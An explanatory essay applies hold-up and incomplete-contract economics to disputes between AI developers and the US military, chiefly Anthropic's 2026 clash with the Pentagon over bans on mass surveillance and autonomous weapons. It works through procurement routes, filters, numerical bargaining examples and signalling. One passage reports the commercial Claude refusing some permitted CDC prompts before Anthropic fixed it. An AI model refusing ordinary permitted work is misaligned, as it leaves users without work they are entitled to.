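# Credible commitment and hold-up between AI developers and national militaries

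## How militaries buy AI models and why developers keep a right to refuse

Armed forces now use large language models, general-purpose AI systems that private companies train mainly for civilian customers, for some of their intelligence and planning work. The developers attach conditions to the models they sell, which has led to disputes with governments, most openly in the United States. Two ideas from the economics of contracts help explain these disputes. Hold-up occurs when one side demands better terms after a deal has begun, taking advantage of money the other side has spent on the relationship and can't recover. Militaries fear this from the companies whose models they depend on. A credible commitment is a promise that will still be in the promiser's interest to keep when the time comes, or that the promiser will be unable to break. Developers fear that the state will not keep its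 promise to respect their limits.

Suppose a military command has spent a year building planning software around one company's model. Its engineers have connected the model to classified databases, its staff have learned where the model tends to go wrong, and its security officers have approved only that model. During a crisis, the commander wants the software to choose and engage targets without a person approving each strike, which the developer's terms forbid. The commander can give up the idea, ask the developer for permission, ignore the terms, or start again with another company's model and lose much of the year's work. The developer is also vulnerable, because it may have spent months adapting the model for classified networks on the understanding that its limits on use would stand, and because its customer grants security clearances and can shut a company out of government work.

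The case is invented, but much of it has real counterparts. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes the spread of the Maven Smart System among the combatant commands, which plan and run operations. The software pools the US military's data sources and helps the Army choose targets. It used Anthropic's model Claude until the Department of Defense moved the work to other models in 2026, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

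### The economic terms

A baker rents a shop and builds a brick oven into the back wall. The oven is a specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much less outside the relationship it serves, because the baker cannot move it to another shop. The lease fixes the rent and the opening hours but does not mention a wider chimney, which the baker turns out to need. The lease is therefore an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every situation that may arise. The landlord owns the wall, so the landlord decides about the chimney. Economists call this power to decide whatever the contract leaves open a residual control right.

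Hold-up occurs if the landlord now agrees to the chimney only in return for double the rent. Before the oven went in, the baker would have taken the empty shop next door instead. That shop was the baker's fallback, meaning what a party gets if the deal ends, and installing the oven has made it a much worse one. The landlord can be held up too. If the landlord had knocked two rooms together to suit the baker, the baker could threaten to leave. People who expect hold-up invest less at the start, and if the baker buys a cheap oven for that reason, both baker and landlord end up poorer.

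The landlord's promise not to raise the rent offers little protection, because keeping it later means giving up money. A clause that fixes the rent for ten years, and that a court will enforce, is a credible commitment. A landlord who owns the whole street may not need the clause if the other tenants can see whether he keeps his promise.

The command invests in integrating the model and the developer invests in adapting it, and both investments would lose value if the relationship ended. Hold-up can arise over a use that nobody foresaw, or that one side foresaw and barred. A refusal right is a developer's contractual or technical power to bar its model from stated purposes. The developer can also grant a waiver, which permits a use that the right would otherwise bar, and can charge for it.

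### Routes to a military customer

Developers can set conditions because the state did not build this technology and can seldom commandeer it. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that commercial firms fund and lead AI development for civilian markets. These firms have plenty of other customers, so the US government has to attract them, except in the rare cases when it uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct companies to give government orders priority.

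Some militaries deal directly with developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) obtained the heavily redacted paperwork and reported on it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange data. This ties them more closely than an ordinary software sale would, and gives each side more to lose if the relationship ends.

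A military can also get a model through another company's product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the government, describes how this worked for Claude. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These partners agreed to Anthropic's conditions. Where the partner is a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the government, the military deals with the developer only indirectly. A dispute over a use then involves three parties and two contracts, and the commander may never have read the document that bans it.

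The remaining route is through cloud providers, which host models on their own servers. The Pentagon already relies on them. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Developers keep more control in some cloud deployments than in others. Anthropic supplied a copy of Claude, which the cloud provider and the Department of Defense tested, and Anthropic could not access it afterwards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a cloud deployment in which OpenAI keeps running the safety software around its model.

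### Procurement contracts and Other Transaction agreements

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that a supplier's right to restrict the government's use of its product depends largely on how the government buys it. She adds that contractors impose such restrictions all the time. Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's standard procurement rules, but Other Transaction agreements do not. The table follows her account of the main pathways.

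| Way of buying | Terms that apply at the start | Room to change limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | The government can ask for wider rights; the vendor must agree and often wants something in return |
| AI feature added to an existing software licence | The terms of the base licence | Little, because a change reopens the whole deal |
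| Order from the General Services Administration's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts | The master agreement | Ordering agencies generally cannot override it |
| Negotiated procurement (FAR Part 15) | Tailored terms that the agency negotiates | Wide, but the process is slow and costly |
| Other Transaction agreement | Whatever the parties write | Whatever the parties write |

The four awards of July 2025 were Other Transaction agreements, which Congress authorized in 10 U.S.C. §§ 4021–4023 for research, prototypes and some production. Bowne explains that an Other Transaction starts from a problem for the supplier to solve, rather than the detailed requirement that begins a FAR purchase, and that the parties can revise the work as they learn. FAR contracts also include standard clauses specific to government contracts, such as termination for convenience, which lets the government end a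 contract even if the supplier is not at fault. The parties to an Other Transaction negotiate most of these terms themselves, including how to handle disputes.

This freedom suits a technology whose uses nobody can list in advance, but it also leaves more to go wrong. A developer can put a right to refuse in the agreement, and the government can insist on an "any lawful use" standard, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits. If the agreement doesn't say what happens to the service during a dispute, there may be no standard clause that does. Pentagon policy narrowed the choice in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" standard.

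### Where a limit can sit

A usage policy is the developer's written list of permitted and forbidden uses, which the contract makes binding. Anthropic's policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with the model. If a commander had broken the policy, Anthropic would first have had to find out, and could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model.

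Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a model may refuse a request even when the contract allows it. The court's order describes a harmless example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Once a model is deployed on military systems, neither side can change its refusals quickly, because Anthropic cannot alter the deployed model and has to train a new one to replace it.

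Militaries have an interest in fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released by the government included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft and that the signed agreement lacks the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted minimal refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed to this.

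Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. The commercial Claude has filters, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and the monitor cannot change the model's behavior. For classified work, OpenAI instead runs and updates the filters itself, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and does not put its models on devices in the field. OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy can.

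Tillipman notes that the arrangement appears to give OpenAI considerable operational control, although the contract permits "all lawful purposes". That would be awkward for a government that objects to company control. If a filter blocks a lawful use, the outcome depends on contract language that OpenAI has not published. A filter is the easiest limit for a developer to enforce, because the developer doesn't need a court or any knowledge of the customer's plans beyond the request itself. This also gives a military more reason to worry about a filter than about any written ban.

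### The 2026 dispute

After Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from certain government systems. The district court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By mid-September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Claude to other models, according to an official Vincent quotes.

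### The case for a refusal right and the case against

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive defended the bans, arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that a company should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians (Amodei, 2026). The argument depends on what a developer knows from training and testing its own model. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei tied the proposed limits to the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and said he did not wish to second-guess military expertise. Toh and Ayoub add that caution is needed even with a person in the loop, since operators may defer too readily to a machine's recommendation. The reliability argument could stop applying if models improve. Amodei accepts that fully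 autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, and offered to work with the department on making them reliable.

The argument about surveillance is different because the worry is that the model would work. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data. Each record reveals little, and assembling millions of them into a portrait of one person used to take too much labor. AI removes that obstacle, so Amodei thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. A change in the law could address this concern, but better engineering could not, since better models make the concern more serious.

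OpenAI names the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It differs from Anthropic mainly in how it tries to secure these limits, relying on existing law and its own filters.

The main objection to a developer's right to refuse is that elected governments, not companies, should decide military matters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument is serious, despite the invective that surrounded it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or forbid a practice. Nobody elected the executives of an AI company, and their successors may hold different views about which wars deserve support. A supplier that bars a lawful use replaces the judgment of public institutions, or their choice not to make one, with its own.

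In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) stresses the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company keeping such control after it accepts the business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, though a commander would have reason to dislike even the control that policy gives the company.

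In his reply, Amodei conceded that the department makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, a limit written down before the sale only describes what is for sale, and a government that wants something else can buy it from another supplier. Where the law doesn't address the surveillance, the company declines to supply the tool but does not forbid the surveillance itself.

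That answer is strong when the contract is signed, provided that rival models are available. It weakens once a command has built its software around one model, and weakens further if the buyer never arranged an alternative. Michael has said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Some defenders of elected control would object to a company's veto even if switching suppliers took no time or money, but for a commander planning an operation, the main problem is the difficulty of switching.

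## The hold-up model applied to a developer and a military

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the change that makes switching partners costly. As Engel and Helland (2024) explain in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, each side begins with many possible partners and ends up with one. Williamson attributed this mainly to investments being specific to the relationship, a property he called "asset specificity". Engel and Helland add that sharing sensitive information can have the same effect. A military that has connected a company's model to its classified databases has both made a specific investment and shared sensitive information.

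### Presses and car bodies

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian use an example to show how much one side can take from the other. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the printer's costs, $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim financial trouble and offer a little over $3,500, and the printer is better off accepting. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 a day at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning earnings that depend on one particular partner and that the partner can therefore take.

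The printer can threaten the publisher too. If the publisher runs a newspaper and has no other press available, the printer can demand more than $5,500 by threatening to remove this one. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat works even if carrying it out would be illegal, because even a short interruption is expensive and a lawsuit takes time. Publishers who fear such threats may also waste money on standby presses they would otherwise not need.

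General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies, tried to prevent hold-up with a contract in 1919. Closed metal bodies required specialized stamping machines, and to persuade Fisher to invest in them, GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. That protected Fisher but left GM unable to go elsewhere if Fisher overcharged, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, with arbitration for disputes. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, GM came to think the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed this explanation of the merger, but the contract still shows how a clause that protects one side can expose the other, which is also the problem with a refusal right.

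Klein and colleagues expected companies with a lot at risk to merge. A military could likewise build its own model or take over a developer, which would then be unable to refuse. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain a drawback of ownership. An owner can intervene in anything the contract does not cover, and cannot credibly promise to do so only when it would help. This can weaken the incentives of the managers who have lost control. A state that owned an AI developer would also struggle to promise credibly that it would leave the developer's safety limits alone.

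### The order of moves

In the standard version of the argument, which also comes from Grossman and Hart, the two sides sign a contract, and each then makes an investment that it cannot recover. Once it becomes clear which of the decisions left open at the start matter, the two sides renegotiate. If they fail to agree, whoever holds the residual control right decides, as the baker's landlord did about the chimney.

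*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons people sign contracts with such gaps. The parties may fail to imagine some events, find others too expensive to write down, or doubt that a court could verify them. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and sometimes one party keeps quiet about a gap to avoid revealing private information. Most of these reasons apply to contracts for a general-purpose AI model, since neither the developer nor the military knows at signing what next year's version will be able to do.

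Grossman and Hart assume that renegotiation costs nothing and that both sides know each other's gains and losses. The parties therefore always settle on the best decision in the end, and the damage lies in what they invested beforehand. Let B(a, q) be one side's benefit after subtracting the cost of its investment a, where q stands for the decisions left open. If that side could count on the best decision, q*, it would invest up to the point where

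∂B(a, q*)/∂a = 0.

But the two sides split the gain from agreement equally, so what each receives depends partly on q⁰, the outcome if talks had failed. Each side therefore invests up to the point where

½ ∂B(a, q*)/∂a + ½ ∂B(a, q⁰)/∂a = 0.

Talks never fail in this model, but the prospect of failure still distorts investment. A military will do less integration work if that work would be of little use to it after talks broke down.

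Grossman and Hart conclude that when a decision matters a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other, the side that cares should control it. In 1990, Hart and John Moore extended the argument to many people and many assets. One of their results is that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it.

### Bargaining over the price

In a hypothetical example with arbitrary units, a military spends 40 integrating a developer's model, and the integrated system then does ordinary work worth 100. Without this developer, the military would use a rival's model worth 30 to it. The developer spends 10 adapting its model, cannot use the adaptation for anyone else, and has no other costs.

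Suppose the two sides leave the price open until the integration is finished. The military has then spent the 40 either way, so continuing is worth 100 − 30 = 70 more to it than switching to its fallback. They split the 70 equally, so the military pays 35 and ends up with 100 − 35 − 40 = 25. It would have had 30 if it had used its fallback from the start, so a military that foresees this never integrates.

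The two sides together are worse off if the military uses its fallback. Integration would give them a combined 100 − 40 − 10 = 50, while the fallback gives the military 30 and the developer nothing. Before integrating, the military would pay at most 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 for the model. Afterwards it would pay up to 70, because it has already spent the 40, and the developer can bargain over that 40 as if it were part of the gain.

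A price fixed in advance solves the problem if someone can enforce it on both sides. At a price of 15, the military nets 100 − 15 − 40 = 45 and the developer nets 15 − 10 = 5, so both do better than they would without a deal. The same is true of any price between 10 and 30.

### Adding a contested use

This version adds a 10 percent chance that the military will want a use the developer objects to. The use would be worth 50 to the military. It would leave the developer 200 worse off, perhaps because customers and staff would leave, or because the developer thinks the use is wrong. The price is still 15, and the military pays it before anyone knows whether it will want that use.

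If the military may use the model without restriction, the contested use adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to its expected net return, bringing it to 50. If the developer may decline that use but must keep supplying everything else, the military's expected net return is 45. If the developer may halt all service when the use comes up, the military also has a 10 percent chance of dropping from 100 to 30, which lowers its expected net return by a further 0.1 × 70 = 7, to 38. The power to halt all service therefore reduces the military's return by more than the ban on the contested use does.

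The deal returns 38 to the military, still more than the 30 from its fallback, but a higher chance of a halt could reverse this. If that chance is h, the deal returns 45 − 70h, which falls to 30 when h = 15/70, or about 21 percent. Above that level, the military stays with its fallback even though it has no complaint about the model's ordinary work.

These figures are based on a halt being final. If the two sides could bargain as smoothly as Grossman and Hart assume, the developer would agree to resume service for half of the 70. The military's return would be 45 − 35h, and it would tolerate a chance of a halt of up to about 43 percent. This is pure hold-up, because the developer would collect 35 for a service the military had already paid for.

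At a price of 15, the developer nets 5 if it can decline the contested use. If it cannot, it expects to net 15 − 10 − (0.1 × 200) = −15, so it will sign only if it keeps the right to refuse. The military prefers a deal with that right, worth 45, to its fallback, worth 30.

The military could offer more money for unrestricted use. The developer would need at least 30 to cover its adaptation and the expected harm, and the military would pay at most 35 before preferring its fallback, so a deal without the refusal right is possible. But the military would net at most 35, at a price of 30, which is 10 less than if it accepted the right at a price of 15. It would net less because it would be compensating the developer for an expected harm of 20 to gain a use with an expected value of 5.

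Bargaining after the event does not make a contract with unrestricted use profitable for the developer either. The use is worth 50 to the military and costs the developer 200, so the developer could pay the military to give it up. If they split the gain evenly, the developer would pay 125 and would still expect to lose 7.5 on the whole contract.

| Arrangement | Military | Developer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
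| No deal | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Price left open until after integration (ordinary work only) | 25 | 25 | 50, but the military never integrates |
| Price of 15, unrestricted use | 50 | −15 | 35 |
| Price of 15, developer may decline the contested use | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Price of 15, developer may halt all service | 38 | 5 | 43 |

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a decision right as the right to pick from an allowed set of decisions, a definition he credits to Herbert Simon. The size of that set matters a great deal here because the stakes differ between decisions. The contested use costs the developer 200 and is worth 50 to the military, so the developer has the better claim to control it. Continuing ordinary service is worth 70 to the military and costs the developer nothing, so the military has the better claim to control that. A contract can separate the two decisions with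 a continuity guarantee, a promise that service for undisputed uses will continue during a dispute and for a set time after the contract ends. These conclusions depend on the numbers, and if the contested use cost the developer only 20, the two sides together would gain by allowing it.

### Laboratory evidence on hold-up

People bargain less ruthlessly than these calculations assume. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, surveyed 26 experiments published between 1993 and 2020. In a typical experiment, an investor spends money they cannot recover, and a partner then proposes how to divide the proceeds. Some partners took everything, and many investors held back. Still, investment was generally higher than it would be if everyone cared only about money. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, almost half of the partners proposed a split that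 gave both sides the same profit after subtracting what the investor had spent.

A developer with the same sense of fairness would take the military's 40 into account. The two sides would then share the true gain of 20 from integration, and the price would be 20. The military would net 40 and would integrate without any price fixed in advance. But it would have to trust the developer to behave this way, which few procurement officers would want to do.

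Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested several contracts on 960 participants. The investment in their experiment directly benefited the partner, as when a supplier spends money on quality. Yang reports that about 40 percent of investors chose the high investment with no contract, and that a fixed-price contract did no better. With an option contract, which let the partner decide whether to buy at the agreed price, the share rose to around 90 percent. The share was lower when the partner could make a new offer instead of using the option, but still higher than with a fixed price. Standard theory implies that an option contract open to renegotiation should be useless, so this result is encouraging for anyone writing contracts with a government.

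In the numerical example, a fixed price makes the military's integration work worthwhile because the military keeps the whole gain from making the software more useful. A fixed price does not motivate the developer's adaptation work, because the military gets that benefit too. With a guaranteed 15, the developer would net 15 by skipping the work and only 5 by doing it. The example therefore works only if the military can check the adaptation before it pays.

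Engel and Helland tested whether the fear of exploitation keeps people out of good deals. Participants named the price at which they would give up a profitable but slightly risky opportunity. In one version, any loss came from chance. In the others, the loss could benefit another participant, who in most cases chose whether to take the money. About a quarter of the students were willing to give up more to avoid a loss involving another person than to avoid the same risk from chance. Among people recruited online who were 30 or over and had negotiating experience, the share was more than a third. Other participants did the opposite, some apparently because they saw an opportunity to exploit their partners. A military strongly averse to dependence might turn down a deal even if the chance of a halt were well below 21 percent.

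These results don't transfer directly to defense contracting, because the subjects were mostly students and decided alone. A defense ministry answers to lawyers, auditors and a legislature, which may make it more cautious or less forgiving.

### Where the theory fits badly

The printer in the classic example wants money, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two uses. A developer that refuses at any price is not trying to extract better terms, so its refusal is not hold-up. In the numerical example, the two sides cannot agree on a waiver because the military would pay at most 50 and the developer would want at least 200. Grossman and Hart allow for disputes about things other than price, such as whether a mine should supply a power station with coal containing less ash, but they assume that a payment can settle any such dispute. The theory therefore explains the military's exposure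 better than the developer's motives, since the military loses 70 from a halt whether the developer acts from conscience or greed.

The state's conduct is in some ways closer to classic hold-up, because Hegseth used his order of January 2026 to seek wider terms from developers that had already adapted their models. The Pentagon could reply that any buyer may ask for different terms, and that it was correcting a mistake in the earlier contracts.

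Another difficulty is that the contested uses were foreseen, since Anthropic's policy named both. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a ban written into the contract is a specific right. Residual control matters for what the contract leaves unsettled, such as whether a borderline case counts as mass surveillance, or what happens to the service while the parties dispute this.

The calculation also omits everyone outside the contract, including people under surveillance and civilians near a strike. Suppose the contested use causes a loss of 20 to the developer and 180 to outsiders. The developer could sell a waiver for 35, which would leave it and the military each 15 better off but everyone together 150 worse off. A refusal right protects outsiders only as far as the developer treats their losses as its own, whether from conscience or from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

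Outsiders can also benefit from a contested use. If it would prevent an attack, its value to the public may be far above 50, and a refusal imposes the loss on people who never agreed to the developer's terms. Hold-up theory shows which contract is best for the two parties, but that contract can still be bad for the public, so the theory does not answer the objection that elected governments should decide such matters.

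### Maskin and Tirole's objection

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the idea that unforeseen events prevent parties from writing good contracts. People who cannot describe a future event may still be able to foresee what it could be worth to them, and Maskin and Tirole argued that they can then do as well as if they had described it in advance. The contract sets up a procedure to follow when the event occurs. Each side reports what is at stake for it, the other side can challenge the report, and penalties make it in each side's interest to be truthful.

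In the numerical example, the two sides need to know only that there is a 10 percent chance of some request worth 50 to the military and costing the developer 200, not whether the contested use will involve drones or phone records. They could then agree that the military may proceed with any such use if it pays 200. The military would not pay 200 for something worth 50, so the two sides would end up with the same payoffs as under the refusal right, 45 and 5.

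Defenders of the older theory reply that the parties may not carry out the penalties. If a penalty would hurt both of them, they will prefer to renegotiate the contract. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that this freedom to renegotiate severely limits the revisions a contract can build in. Grossman and Hart observe that when the parties can adjust only a payment between them, one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side then has a reason to make a report that would cost it money.

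The procedure also requires each side to know the other's stakes well enough to challenge a false report. If a developer claims a cost of 200, the military cannot easily tell whether the true cost is 20 and the developer wants a larger payment. The developer may lack the clearance to learn why the military wants the use. If neither side can estimate even roughly how likely a dispute is, they have no basis for the contract.

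These replies are convincing about elaborate schemes of reports and penalties, but they don't justify leaving everything in the contract open. The parties can agree on what will happen during a dispute without foreseeing what it will be about. For example, a clause that keeps ordinary service running during any dispute protects the military's 70 without naming specific uses.

### Contracts and feelings of entitlement

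Standard hold-up theory assumes that parties who break off a negotiation are only comparing payoffs. Hart and Moore (2008) argue in *Contracts as Reference Points* that resentment matters too, because each side judges the outcome against what the contract led it to feel entitled to. A side that feels shortchanged "shades", meaning it performs less well than it could. A flexible contract lets the parties adapt to events but gives them more to feel shortchanged about, while a rigid one prevents some of these quarrels but rules out some useful changes.

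An "any lawful use" clause is very flexible. The military will feel entitled to everything the law permits, while a developer that signed hoping for restraint may resent uses it has no legal ground to contest. The developer could then assign weaker engineers to the work or be slow to explain a fault. A written list of banned uses makes such resentment less likely, but it also bars uses that both sides might later accept.

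Hart took the idea further in a 2009 paper, which Bartling and Schmidt (2012) summarize in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*. He assumed that when one party reopens a contract, the other sees an attempt at hold-up, loses all trust, and stops doing the helpful things that no contract can require. Such help is valuable to a military because much of what it needs to know about a model's failures is in the heads of the developer's staff, and a contract can more easily oblige them to answer questions than to volunteer a warning.

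Bartling and Schmidt tested whether a contract influences renegotiation beyond determining what each side gets if talks fail. In their experiment, a seller agreed to deliver a good on Wednesday. The good was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on the wrong one, and there was a 60 percent chance that Wednesday would be the wrong day. If it was, the seller could ask for a higher price in return for changing the day. Other pairs bargained over the same sums, with the same payoffs if they failed to agree, but had no prior contract. Sellers with a contract asked for price increases that averaged 45 percent less, and buyers with a contract were more likely to reject an increase of a given size.

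An even split of the 70 therefore probably overstates what a developer could extract after signing at 15. The developer would hesitate to ask for another 35, and the military might refuse to pay it even if refusing left it worse off. Smaller demands benefit the military, but its greater willingness to refuse makes a complete breakdown more likely.

Other parts of the theory have weaker support. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008), in an experiment also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, found that parties often chose rigid contracts even though these ruled out trade in some circumstances. They concluded that competition before signing makes the terms seem legitimate. Bartling and Schmidt looked for a similar effect in renegotiation but did not find that competition made the initial contract more influential. Erlei and Reinhold (2012) reran the Fehr experiment in *To Choose or Not to Choose*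 and again found that contracts served as reference points, but their participants shaded in substantially different ways.

The idea helps explain why the 2026 dispute was so bitter. Anthropic's reference point seems to have been its usage policy and the Pentagon's the law, so each could sincerely believe that the other was trying to change the bargain.

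## How a military can tell a safety refusal from a bargaining tactic

A developer that objects to autonomous strikes on principle and one that hopes for more money can both tell a commander that the model is not safe enough for the job. The military cannot easily check this claim, because the developer knows far more about how its model fails.

The right response to a refusal depends on whether the developer is an opportunist or principled. An opportunist will give way if the military pays, or perhaps if it just waits. A principled developer will not give way in either case, so a military that mistakes it for an opportunist and applies pressure may lose the supplier and still not get the use it wanted. A military that mistakes an opportunist for a principled developer gives up a use that the developer would have allowed for a modest sum.

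### Costly signals

Both kinds of developer can easily make statements about safety, so these statements don't help a military tell them apart. Economists look instead for a costly signal, an action that burdens one type of person or firm much more than another. Michael Spence analyzed an example in 1973 in which employers cannot observe a job applicant's ability. If able people find studying easier, employers can use a degree to identify them, even if they learned nothing useful.

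A developer can send such a signal by listing its limits before the military signs. In the numerical example, the military would pay at most 35 for an unrestricted model and at most 30 for one that excludes the contested use, so listing the limit can cost the developer up to 5. A principled developer, which would lose 200 from the contested use, faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20 and will give up 5 to avoid it. If an opportunist would really lose only 20, its expected loss is 2, so it has no reason to give up 5. When listing costs the full 5, it is worthwhile only for a developer whose true loss exceeds 50.

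An opportunistic developer might still list the limit if it planned to sell a waiver later. To recover the 5, it would have to charge 50 for the waiver, the full value of the use to the military. It could charge more only if it could also threaten to halt ordinary service. A listed limit is therefore most informative when the developer cannot make that threat and turns down money for a waiver.

Real buyers do not know these costs and have to rely on rough frequencies. Suppose a military thinks a new supplier is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. Suppose also that 90 percent of principled firms list their limits before signing, and that 30 percent of opportunists do so too, perhaps because they copied a rival's policy. These figures are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known,

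P(principled | limit listed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Suppose 90 of 100 principled firms and 30 of 100 opportunists list their limits in advance. Of the 120 firms that list limits, 90 are principled, or 75 percent. Of the 80 firms that list nothing, only 10 are principled, or 12.5 percent. A military should therefore be much more suspicious of an objection that the developer first raises after the integration work is done.

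The military's conclusion also depends on its initial estimate. A military that first gives a supplier a 20 percent chance of being principled will raise this to about 43 percent when it sees a listed limit. Two officials who start with different estimates can therefore read the same contract and reasonably disagree about the company's motives.

A second sign that a firm is principled helps less if opportunists that show the first sign are also likely to show the second. Suppose 80 percent of principled firms would help a customer move to a rival, and 20 percent of opportunists would. If listing limits in advance and offering this help are independent within each group, a firm that does both has a 92 percent chance of being principled. But an opportunist shrewd enough to list its limits may also know to appear helpful. If 60 percent of the opportunists that list limits would also offer help,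 the chance falls to 80 percent.

### Anthropic's conduct

The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere is that it set its limits before the military depended on Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the usage policy for the department's work always contained the two bans that later caused the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's restrictions as the status quo for two years. During that time, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

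Narrow wording is another sign of principle, because a developer seeking leverage gains from limits broad enough to catch many ordinary requests. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic it would have to remove every restriction before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans, which suggests it was separating the limits it cared about from those it didn't. An opportunist might pad its list with restrictions it planned to trade away, and so drop most of them too, but it would then have traded away the last two as well.

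An offer to help a customer leave is evidence about the developer's motives, because hold-up works only if the customer would lose a lot by leaving. In the numerical example, if the developer's help raised the military's fallback from 30 to 80, the military's loss from a halt would fall from 70 to 20, and so would the most the developer could extract. An opportunist that made such an offer and kept it would weaken its own bargaining position.

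Amodei repeatedly offered this help in private emails to the Pentagon. In a public statement on February 26, Anthropic promised to "enable a smooth transition to another provider" without disrupting military operations. The Washington Times (2026) quoted another promise to keep the models available "on the expansive terms we have proposed for as long as required". Those terms still included the two bans, so Anthropic was offering to continue the undisputed work, which is the work a military most fears losing. It repeated the transition promise in its reply to Hegseth's announcement, and on March 5 it offered to supply its models at nominal cost during the changeover, with support from its engineers.

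The earlier offers are better evidence than the later ones. By March 5 the president had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, and an opportunist would have offered help under that threat too. The private emails were also less useful as publicity. Still, a company gives up little by making an offer until the customer accepts it, and the department could reasonably have wanted the offer written into the contract.

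Anthropic also put revenue at risk. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with the company's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But Anthropic told the court that the penalties, if they stood in full, could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. It refused the Pentagon's terms two days after Hegseth threatened the designation, so it knew it risked large losses, although it may have expected the government to back down or the courts to intervene.

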